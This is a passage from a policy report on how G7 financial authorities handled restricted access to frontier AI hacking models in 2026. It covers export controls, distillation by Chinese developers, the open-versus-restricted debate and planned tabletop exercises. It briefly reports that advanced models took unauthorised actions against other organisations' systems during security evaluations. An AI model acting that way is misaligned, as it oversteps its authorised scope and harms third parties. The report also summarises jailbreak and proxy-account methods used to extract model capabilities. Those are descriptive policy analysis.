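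In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and its future models. Lutnick added that Commerce could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed, according to DW. Anthropic had little room to bargain because it was preparing to go public, and investors dislike products that the government can shut off at short notice.

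According to the Atlantic Council, the settlement that ended the controls kept Mythos 5 with approved American organisations, so foreigners still could not use it. Access was now limited by an understanding between Anthropic and the government instead of an export control. In one respect this was worse for the Paris bank, because there was no published procedure for a foreign bank to follow. Under the directive, Anthropic could at least apply for a licence to serve a foreign customer, using the procedure in Lutnick's letter.

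Macron's forecast was partly right. Access to Fable 5 widened within two weeks, but he had been asked about Mythos, which mattered more to banks. Japan was still negotiating for Mythos in early July, although Bessent had told Katayama in May of plans to grant access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*.

Japan had found one alternative before the ban. On 29 May OpenAI agreed to give certain Japanese financial institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version not on general sale, according to the Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). It would do so "in coordination with the U.S. government", so this alternative also involved Washington.

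The table shows what an American company would sell to a bank such as the one in Paris, which was not a Glasswing partner.

| Dates in 2026 | Models on general sale | Models for finding vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April to 8 June | GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models | Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's approval, and British and euro area banks were still waiting in May |
| 9 to 12 June | Fable 5 as well, with safeguards against hacking | Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners only |
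| 12 to 26 June | Fable 5 off for everyone, older models still on sale | Mythos 5 off for everyone, including American banks |
| 26 to 30 June | Fable 5 still off, GPT-5.6 for selected partners only | Mythos 5 for listed American organisations only |
| July | Fable 5 from 1 July, GPT-5.6 cleared for wide release on about 8 July | Mythos 5 for approved American organisations only |

At every stage the bank could buy a capable general model, and GPT-5.5 had scored close to Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests. The bank's disadvantage was real but smaller than the word "ban" suggests. It could not buy a model without safeguards that get in the way of security work, and it had no assurance that the service would stay similar from month to month.

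### Who gets new models after July

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the government cleared it for a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which usually sides with the Democrats, regards this sequence as a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is closer to the political right, had reached the same conclusion in June.

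The administration can answer that OpenAI consented to the delay, which lasted less than two weeks. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's newest models, when refusing the request would have been reckless. OpenAI also complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

The departments finished the framework in early August, roughly on time, but the White House decided not to publish it. The Center for American Progress called the framework the final action the executive order required, which implies that the Treasury had set up its clearinghouse by then.

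Some secrecy in these reviews is normal, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could study them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted that governments may reasonably review models with strong hacking skills before release, but objected that companies cannot tell what rules apply to them. Export controls on encryption used to state the key length above which an exporter needed permission, while the government kept its codebreaking methods secret. Similarly, a public measure of AI capability could trigger a review that uses classified tests. Mayer Brown also suggested that Commerce could publish a control describing the technical features that concern it.

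The criteria and procedure for joining the list of partners were not public either. The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* that membership had become one of the most sought-after privileges in American business, and that companies did not understand how the programme worked. A bank on the list can use a new model to find and fix security holes in its code before criminals get access to anything similar, while its competitors wait. The Center for American Progress worried that a president could use such a list to reward friends. It offered no evidence that this had happened, but nobody outside the government could check.

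Several senators wrote to the administration to ask about the framework, and members of Congress introduced bills on frontier AI. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress sets out a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A published law would help foreign banks too, even if it favoured Americans, because the banks could find out what to apply for and plan around a refusal.

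The framework was still unpublished by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both pieces come from one critic, but the gaps he describes are factual, and the administration could fill them by publishing an unclassified summary.

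The uncertainty over foreign governments could affect financial authorities more than the uncertainty over companies. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Those tests let British officials use their own results to tell banks what was coming. If the framework requires developers to show a covered model only to the American government until the 30 days are over, the institute would start testing later, and the Bank of England would have to rely on what Washington or the developer chose to share. The framework is formally voluntary, so a developer could still refuse to join, but the events of June make that unlikely.

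## Which AI should stay open and which should be restricted

The Commerce Department issued the June directive because it thought two American models were dangerous in foreign hands. Two weeks earlier, the G7's digital ministers had agreed on a text about the benefits of sharing AI, with US support. The two positions are compatible because the ministers were writing about published models and the directive covered hosted ones. But they remain compatible only while published models are much less capable than the best hosted services.

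### What the digital ministers agreed

In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 ministers called AI openness "a cornerstone of technological leadership and innovation". They said it spreads AI more widely, helps researchers in different countries work together and turns discoveries into useful products sooner. Their separate statement on openness, which draws on an OECD paper, also lists value for money, adaptation to particular industries and "strategic digital autonomy" as benefits. Autonomy would matter most to the Paris bank, because it would not need a foreign government's goodwill if it ran its own copy of a model.

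In the G7 statement, members also acknowledge that they should weigh openness against dual-use concerns (the same model can do good and harm), security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks. The ministers asked for more work on the risks of AI "that is not fully open", such as malicious use. This phrase is odd because a criminal can get at least as much from a model whose weights, code and training data are all public, and the ministers put that kind at the top of their scale.

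The Open Source Initiative (2026), a non-profit that promotes open-source software, helped to draft the statement over three months and took part in the negotiations, which probably explains the close attention to licences. The ministers wanted to discourage "open washing", in which a company advertises a model as more open than it is. Their four labels will help a bank's lawyers judge whether the bank may use a model commercially. The labels don't cover what a model can do, which the bank's security staff need to know, so a model that translates menus and one that writes exploits get the same label if their licences match.

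The typology does not cover hosted services, because every tier requires published weights. The ministers therefore had no label for gated access, although Anthropic was already supplying Mythos Preview that way. In the declaration, they recognised that criminals may misuse AI in cyber attacks and in developing chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and they planned talks on making countries' risk assessments easier to compare. They did not specify a capability level above which a developer should hold a model back.

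At Évian, less than three weeks later, the leaders were discussing who should have access at all. Their statement refers to the risk of technology leaking, and officials discussed the trusted partners scheme on the sidelines. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, wanted tighter regulation to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and people who threaten cyber security, though he added that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He accepted that some people should be refused access but disagreed with Washington about whether French users should be among them.

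### The case for restricting the strongest services

Supporters of restriction have several different reasons, and these do not all justify the same restriction.

Defenders need time to repair their software before attackers get equally good tools. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute uses "preparation time" for the period between defenders getting the best hosted models and an open-weight model catching up. Open-weight models may have few safeguards even before anyone alters them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the safety non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

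This is a good argument for something like Project Glasswing but a poor one for the June directive, which took away the defenders' access too. The time also does not help a bank that cannot use the model.

Rivals could use the service themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents from China and found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This gives some support to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's worry about foreign military intelligence, although training on a model's answers is different from using the model to break into a bank.

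Restriction helps most where the American model is much better than the alternatives, because attackers have other tools. Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August 2026, the American model was much better at writing exploits but not at finding flaws. Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. So there is a decent case for controlling services that write exploits and a much weaker one for controlling a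 general model that refuses to write them.

Access also gives governments bargaining power, because a government that can switch a service off can ask for something in return for leaving it on. *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* (Li, 2026) describes the dispute as one over who can use the most powerful systems, on what conditions, and whether governments can switch access off. Japan's largest banks took their request for Mythos to US Treasury Secretary Bessent. There is no public evidence that he asked for anything in return, but Washington could, for example, ask its partners to adopt American rules on which staff may use a model.

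Bargaining over access works against the aim of giving defenders time, because a foreign bank cannot use the AI to look for flaws in its own systems while Washington negotiates terms. Cutting off a customer also weakens future leverage, because it gives the customer a reason to find another supplier.

### Distillation

The American government's most detailed complaint is about distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model, keeps the good answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the strong model's weights. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's models further, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*,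 a Reuters report from November 2026.

Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. Google researchers developed it in 2015 for image and speech systems, and AI companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people largely accept it in academic research, as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. A Chinese company that ignores this has broken its contract, but whether it has also stolen intellectual property is a harder legal question.

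In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April, after these accusations, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

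On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the customer's country, and spread their requests over pools of paid accounts. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the data distilled from other models.

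Bessent threatened sanctions in cases that amount to theft, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China’s development and progress in the AI industry", according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitments, NDTV reported.

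China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations "unfounded", CNN reported. People who accept that Chinese companies distil American models still disagree about how much it matters. In their advisory, the agencies called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' AI development. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

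Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for that report. They show that the practice is widespread, but not how much of the improvement comes from it. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without. Counting requests isn't enough, because a million answers about customer service won't teach a model to find software flaws.

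GLM-5.3's CyberGym score suggests that distillation is not the whole explanation. Before the directive, only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 passed risky security questions to a weaker model. Z.ai would have struggled to collect many of the two models' best answers on hacking, so GLM-5.3 must have gotten a good part of that skill from weaker American models or from Z.ai's own training.

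According to the agencies, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, and both models were on general sale. To prevent distillation by limiting access, a government would therefore have to restrict generally available models, which are most of what American AI companies sell. Limiting Mythos 5 to approved users would not stop companies from distilling those models.

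The agencies recommended narrower measures. Providers should check customers' identities more thoroughly and look for accounts that run day and night or new subscriptions that reach their usage limits almost immediately. Providers can also give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning or switch them to a weaker model without notice.

These measures could cause trouble for banks. A bank that wants to search all its old code would open a new account and run it at full capacity around the clock, as a distiller would. If the provider quietly switched the bank to a weaker model, the bank would find few flaws and might conclude that its code was in good shape. It would be safer for the provider to approve the bank beforehand and agree how heavily it will use the service. Gated access is therefore useful even if the goal is to give access to as many banks as possible.

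### The case for openness

Banks are so closely connected that an ally without access to the restricted AI is a weak point for the others. An attacker who broke into a Tokyo bank's payment system could send false instructions to banks in New York, and the New York banks could not prevent this by fixing their own systems. Von der Leyen made this argument at Évian. A deal on wider access would also let G7 countries build stronger defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The danger from China, which Washington cited to justify excluding foreigners, is therefore also a reason to give some of them access.

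One reasonable reply is that foreign banks already get the patches for shared software, so excluding them leaves mainly their in-house code exposed. Another is that every new user adds an account that criminals could steal.

American companies may also lose customers. Macron said it was in Washington's interest to share Mythos more widely, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, Japan Today reported. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that the shutdown showed the need to "build out and diversify", according to AP's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Earlier that month, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said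 that Europe, Canada and others could be extremely vulnerable if cut off.

Some of this is salesmanship, since Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, went to Évian to promote AI that customers own and run themselves, which is what his company sells. Macron also overstated his point. Critics say Europe is years behind its American rivals, so a French bank that wants the best model will go on buying it from an American company for some time. Meanwhile, the bank can keep an American service for jobs that can wait, such as searching old code, and use something else for jobs that must not stop, such as checking payments for fraud. American companies would then lose some sales but keep the bank as a customer.

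An open-weight model is the obvious candidate for jobs that must not stop, because nobody can switch it off. AISI points out that the maker cannot change it either, so a bank could test one version thoroughly and keep it for three years. The bank's staff can examine the model's files and test its behaviour, but they cannot tell from its billions of numbers whether it has a hidden weakness. The G7's concern about supply chains applies here, especially since the best open-weight model for security work in October 2026 was Chinese.

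Open-weight models are cheaper too. One long attempt at a simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the makers' advertised prices, the same attempt would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. A thousand attempts at $85 would cost $85,000, which is a small expense for a large bank but not for a small savings bank. The lower prices of open-weight models would help the smaller bank, but they help criminals just as much.

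Finally, restriction delays access to similar capabilities by only months. On 16 October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, showed GLM-5.3 matching the security skills that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's tests of the older GLM-5.2 found a gap of four months on short tasks and just under seven on simulated network attacks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

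These gaps are measured in time, and models released a short time apart can still differ greatly in ability. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model at its release. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

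GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview when Anthropic tested both models on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so on this skill the head start that worried finance ministers in the spring lasted about four months.

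### What a head start is worth: an invented example

Suppose, in an invented example, a bank uses a new hosted model to search its code and finds 2,000 flaws, of which it can repair 60 a week. Epoch AI's estimate implies that an open-weight model with the same skills will appear six to seven months (26 to 30 weeks) after the hosted one.

If criminals get an equivalent tool after 26 to 30 weeks, a bank that has the model from the first day will have repaired 1,560 to 1,800 flaws by then and have 200 to 440 left. If the bank gets access 13 weeks late, it has only 13 to 17 weeks for repairs, so it fixes 780 to 1,020 flaws and has 980 to 1,220 left. At AISI's lower figure of four months, or about 17 weeks, the bank would have 980 flaws left with immediate access and 1,760 with late access.

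Even the bank with immediate access doesn't finish its repairs before criminals catch up, because it needs more than 33 weeks. An extra month of either head start or access allows about 260 more repairs. A bank that doubled its repair rate to 120 a week would finish in 17 weeks, before criminals caught up. Hiring more engineers, if the bank can find them, may therefore help it more than earlier access.

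The order of the repairs matters as much as the number. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 flaws are critical and the bank fixes those first, which takes five weeks at 60 a week. The bank with late access then finishes its critical repairs by week 18, at least eight weeks before criminals catch up, so the delay seems to do little harm.

But critical flaws are often in old systems that are hard to change. If the bank can repair only 20 of them a week, it needs 15 weeks to repair all 300. With immediate access, it still finishes well before an open-weight model arrives in week 26. With access 13 weeks late, it repairs only 260 by then, and 40 critical flaws are still open when criminals get the tool. Frank Elderson of the ECB had warned in the spring that Mythos can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

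The calculation so far assumes that nobody gets the hosted model's abilities early. Suppose instead that criminals steal the weights in week 10. CNN reported in September that, according to Google's threat researchers, hackers increasingly target AI companies' models and source code, so such a theft is plausible. By week 10, the bank that had access from the start has repaired 600 flaws, including all 300 critical ones if those took no longer than the others, while the bank waiting for access has repaired none.

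| Flaws left out of 2,000 | Open-weight model arrives in week 26 | Open-weight model arrives in week 30 | Theft in week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access from the first day | 440 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Access 13 weeks late | 1,220 | 980 | 2,000 |

Misuse is less damaging than theft when the provider can respond. If a criminal with a customer account finds a jailbreak in week 10, the provider can block it and close the account. This preserves most of the head start, but the criminal keeps any exploits the model has already written.

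Opponents of wider access would say that more users make a leak more likely. To include this in the example, suppose that admitting foreign banks causes a leak in week 20, whereas an open-weight model would otherwise have arrived in week 26. A foreign bank admitted from the first day would have 800 flaws left when the leak happened. If it had been kept out for 13 weeks and there had been no leak, it would have had 1,220 left when the open-weight model arrived. The bank therefore gains from being admitted unless the leak comes before week 13.

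The American bank does worse, because it would have had access either way and the leak leaves it with 800 flaws instead of 440. So an official in Washington and one in Paris could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether to admit the Paris bank. Hospitals and small firms that would never get access would side with the American official, since a leak would leave them less time and they gain nothing directly from the Paris bank's repairs.

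The example understates the risk to defenders because it assumes that the danger begins when an open-weight model arrives. For software that many firms share, it can begin when a patch is published. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A bank that relies on other people's patches may therefore have only days to install them, however long a head start it gets on its own code.

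### Where the line could go

No G7 text draws a line between AI that should stay open and AI that governments should restrict. The ministers' openness labels don't depend on what a model can do, and the Évian statement doesn't mention access. In October France, as G7 president, published a summary of a digital ministers' meeting. The summary mentions closer coordination on AI risks, but it was not a joint text because the United States would not join the other six, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026).

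A sensible policy would restrict AI based on whether a release can be reversed after a mistake and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Model weights are the clearest case because nobody can recall them. But withholding them improves security only while the model's skills are scarce. When anyone can download a model that is as good at hacking, keeping the weights private protects nobody, though the developer may have commercial reasons to do so.

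Services that write exploits are harder to classify as open or restricted. Even Z.ai first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, Axios reported, and by October anyone could download the weights. Limiting access gives those partners a short head start if the developer intends to publish the model anyway. For a service that stays hosted, the bigger problem is deciding who gets access. An allied bank should be able to read the conditions for approval, and it should get notice before it loses access, except in an emergency. The nationality of its engineers is a poor test, and Washington would learn more from whether the bank checks its staff and keeps a record of what they ask the model.

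Vulnerability reports should stay private until a patch exists, but the people who can fix the software must be able to see them, whichever country they work in. Z.ai, a Chinese company, has a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, eWeek reported. Banks in every G7 country run Linux, so Z.ai's reports may protect them. A public ledger like this is safe if it leaves out the details needed to write an exploit.

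Test methods should be mostly public so that a bank in Frankfurt and a regulator in Ottawa can compare results, but the test questions should stay secret. G7 digital ministers agreed in October to consider common ways of assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. A separate, non-G7 agreement, which the French presidency announced on 9 November, would put non-sensitive test results in a public directory. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the seven companies that took part, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

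The table applies this reasoning to six kinds of item. The main uncertainty is in the third row, where governments would have to trust each other's choice of users.

| Item | Open or restricted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Open, except for models whose hacking skills are well ahead of any published model | Nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards |
| General hosted models | Open to buyers in all G7 countries, with identity checks for very heavy use | The provider can fix or withdraw them, and the checks make distillation harder |
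| Services that find flaws and write exploits | Restricted to approved defenders, including allied banks, on published conditions | They help attackers too, but shutting out allies leaves connected banks exposed |
| Vulnerability reports | Restricted to the supplier and affected authorities until a patch exists, then open | Early publication helps attackers, and secrecy after the patch helps nobody install it |
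| Defensive tools, such as programs that test patches or detect intruders | Open | Small banks can't afford to build them, and attackers gain little from them |
| Test methods | Methods and general results open, test questions restricted | Countries need comparable results, and developers could train models on published questions |

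## July to October 2026: warnings, joint exercises and shared reporting

G7 financial authorities kept preparing for attacks while governments and companies argued over access. In July 2026 the authorities announced that they had completed a joint exercise on 18 May, the first day of the finance ministers' meeting in Paris and less than four weeks before the June directive.

### The cross-border exercise

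Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part in the 2026 exercise, which simulated a large cyber attack on all the G7 countries, according to the Bank of Canada (2026). The CEG used it to test improvements it had identified in earlier simulations and workshops to how authorities respond to an incident, recover from it and communicate in a crisis.

The authorities did not mention AI as part of the scenario. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than six weeks earlier, and an exercise of this size probably takes longer than that to plan.

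The authorities published no findings either. Secrecy is reasonable, because a list of weak points in a crisis plan would help attackers, but it means outsiders cannot check the authorities' claim that the exercise went well. The one concrete result they announced was a long-term strategy for holding exercises more often and more consistently. The group needed one because two years had passed since the previous cross-border exercise. At the pace the AI Security Institute had measured, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows about thirtyfold in two years.

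American officials seemed happy with this kind of cooperation. Francis Brooke, performing the duties of deputy secretary at the US Treasury (2026), looked forward to "deepening practical cooperation" through the CEG as the United States prepared to take over the G7 presidency.

The exercise did not test banks' computers. Supervisors can do that with simulated break-ins, called threat-led penetration tests, which the *G-7 Fundamental Elements for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* recommends alongside other tools. If the Paris bank had backups that attackers could easily reach, a penetration test might expose the problem. A cross-border exercise would not, because the people who write the scenario decide how badly the bank is hit and how soon it recovers. But a penetration test would not show the Banque de France whether the Bank of Japan would respond if contacted.

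### Deciding in advance what to repair

In early July Katayama told Jiji Press that the G7 was preparing to examine common standards for AI security and defence. She expected the talks to cover the related criteria and closer cooperation against cyber attacks, and she wanted to act as a bridge between the United States and Europe. She worried that attackers might use advanced Chinese models, which an agreement with Washington over Mythos would not prevent.

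Her most practical idea was that banks should identify their critical areas before they receive a long list of flaws. The Paris bank might rank payments and deposits first, money-laundering checks second and its staff newsletter last. If an AI model then reported 2,000 flaws, staff could sort them by system in a few hours instead of debating each one. Minor flaws on a route to the payment system would still need higher priority.

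A common standard would help most with shared suppliers. If the Japanese regulator wants a supplier to fix its payment software first and the French regulator wants it to start with identity checks, the supplier cannot satisfy both. Agreed priorities would give it one list to work through. The authorities would have to keep the public version fairly general, because criminals who knew the detailed order could target the systems due to be fixed last.

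The G7's cyber security agencies, which meet separately from the finance track, took a similar view. In a declaration of 27 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) supported "smart, efficient patching to target the most critical vulnerabilities". The agencies did not agree on which vulnerabilities those are, and the reports of the G7's October meetings do not mention a common standard for repairs.

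Katayama said Japan's Financial Services Agency was also considering drills in which financial institutions would face attacks involving advanced AI models. She thought finance could do this "ahead of other industries". The drills would need suitable models, and she was still negotiating for Mythos. Japan could perhaps have started with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had agreed in May to give to certain Japanese institutions.

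### Bailey's letter to the G20

On 28 August Andrew Bailey, as chair of the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. The FSB published the letter on 31 August, the day the ministers and governors began a two-day meeting in Asheville, North Carolina.

Bailey wrote at length about older dangers, including higher energy prices, fragile government debt markets and investors who borrow to buy shares (FSB, 2026). He thought cyber risk was the most immediate concern with frontier AI. He wrote that the models might "alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", and that dependence on a few suppliers made a system-wide loss of confidence more likely (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*).

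Economics may be the least obvious of the three. A working exploit cost roughly $1,000 in Epoch AI's later report on GLM-5.3. At that price, criminals can afford to attack targets that used to be hardly worth a skilled person's time, such as a small savings bank.

The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance* reported that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Bailey was also concerned that advanced models had taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems during security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute.

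Bailey asked governments to make "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" a priority. Many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to the letter, as reported by Seers. Bailey also warned that differences between countries in law, cyber skills and ability to recover could become a source of vulnerability, since "AI will not respect national borders".

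An American official could cite this request to support testing models before release, and a French official could cite its phrase "on a global basis" to support sharing them. Bailey probably wanted both. In May he had said that British banks' access to Mythos was caught up in an American process he could not explain. But he introduced the request with "in my view", so it did not commit the FSB's members, and the finance ministers who received it mostly do not decide how companies release AI models.

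His requests to banks were closer to the FSB's usual work. He asked them to make sure that they and their most important technology suppliers could respond to an attack and recover from it, and to prepare for "a higher volume of vulnerabilities and a faster pace of patching". For the Paris bank, this means having staff who can test and install many patches a week, and asking its payment software supplier what would happen if every customer needed help on the same day.

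The FSB itself promised little. It was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

### What the G20 kept at Asheville

The ministers and governors took up very little of this. In the chair's statement from the G20 (2026), they welcomed investment in AI while recognising the importance of addressing risks, "including potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks". They also wanted to use AI to strengthen cyber resilience, and looked forward to an FSB paper on sound practices for financial firms adopting AI.

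They did not mention the release of models, the concentration of suppliers or faster patching. They urged countries "to avoid unnecessary export restrictions" in the same paragraph as the sentence on AI risks, but this was about supply chains, and the next sentence is about fertiliser.

China rejected four of the statement's 17 paragraphs, so the ministers issued no joint communiqué. None of the four mentions AI, so China's objections don't explain the thin wording on AI. Kirton (2026), in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*, writes that the American hosts tried to focus on uncontroversial subjects such as growth and debt. He counted 41 commitments, one on AI itself and one related to it, and concluded that the ministers had largely left AI to the G20's innovation ministers.

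The G20 innovation ministers met at Chapel Hill on 1 and 2 September. They called on countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder companies' innovation, including in AI, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). They also said that AI's benefits depend on companies deploying it securely and reliably. Governments could satisfy both Bailey and these ministers more easily with voluntary testing before release than with a licensing law.

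### The Bangkok agreement on tabletop exercises

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, during the IMF's annual meetings, and agreed to hold tabletop exercises on frontier AI. Katayama told reporters that ministers had approved the idea after finance deputies discussed it, The Indian Express reported. She did not say which country first proposed it.

A Japanese finance ministry official said the G7's financial authorities would simulate AI-driven cyber attacks to check whether existing protocols work, then revise their manuals. Private financial institutions might join, depending on the simulation.

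This is more specific than anything in the finance ministers' May communiqué. The May exercise had tested how authorities coordinate in a large attack, whereas the planned ones would deal specifically with attacks that use AI. The official gave few details of the scenarios. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) likened them to the cyber catastrophes that insurers have spent years modelling, which are events that hit many customers together, such as the failure of a cloud company they all use. An insurer can cover one bank's losses from the premiums of the others, but not if all of them have losses at the same time.

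Two days after the meeting, officials had not announced a date for the tabletop exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The G7 does not appear to have published a date or results since.

### How a tabletop exercise could run

The following exercise is invented, but its procedures come from the CEG's 2020 guidance on exercises and its 2025 principles for collective response.

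The planners start with a measurable objective, such as "agree within two hours whether to activate the joint response" rather than "improve cooperation". They invite technical specialists, lawyers and press officers from each authority, and perhaps a software supplier and some banks. They also prepare extra events, known as injects, that the facilitator can introduce to steer the discussion.

At 10:00 in Paris, 4:00 in New York and early evening in Tokyo, the exercise facilitator announces that a Japanese bank has found false payment instructions in its systems. The participants have agreed to activate the joint response when an incident disrupts important services in two countries, but this one has so far disrupted them in only one. The Japanese supervisor has to say whether and when it would warn the others anyway.

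The first inject is a message from the company that makes the payment software. Its engineers believe the attackers used an AI model. Using a model of their own, they have found twelve flaws in the program but have only one patch ready. Forty banks in the G7 countries run the program.

Each authority now has to decide what to tell its banks. Banks that know about all twelve flaws can choose what to switch off, but each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely. The G7 Cyber Expert Group suggests labelling information to show how widely people may share it and, where appropriate, keeping the source anonymous. The Japanese supervisor could therefore describe the flaws without naming the bank. An agreed order of repairs would help, because the banks would know which patch to install first as the other eleven arrived over the following days.

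Several banks then want to cut their connections to the Japanese bank. The participants discuss who can approve this and what evidence they would need before reconnecting. One of the CEG's examples of a prepared measure is a bank holiday, in which the authorities order banks to close for a time. If Japan closed its banks, banks in London and Paris would not receive money they were expecting. Ministers would have to be involved in that decision, including one in Washington, where it would be night.

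Next the facilitator describes a fake video of a finance minister announcing a freeze on deposits. The authorities have to agree on who will deny it and whether the others will use the same wording. A press officer might point out that the cyber security agencies are holding their own crisis call and preparing a different statement. The CEG expects this kind of overlap and advises planning for staff who belong to several groups at once.

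Straight after an exercise, participants hold a short "hot debrief" while memories are fresh. According to the G7 guidance, assessors should look at whether people judged the problem correctly, followed existing procedures, acted effectively and knew what others were doing. The guidance also warns against encouraging people to aim for high marks, because they may then hide problems instead of finding them.

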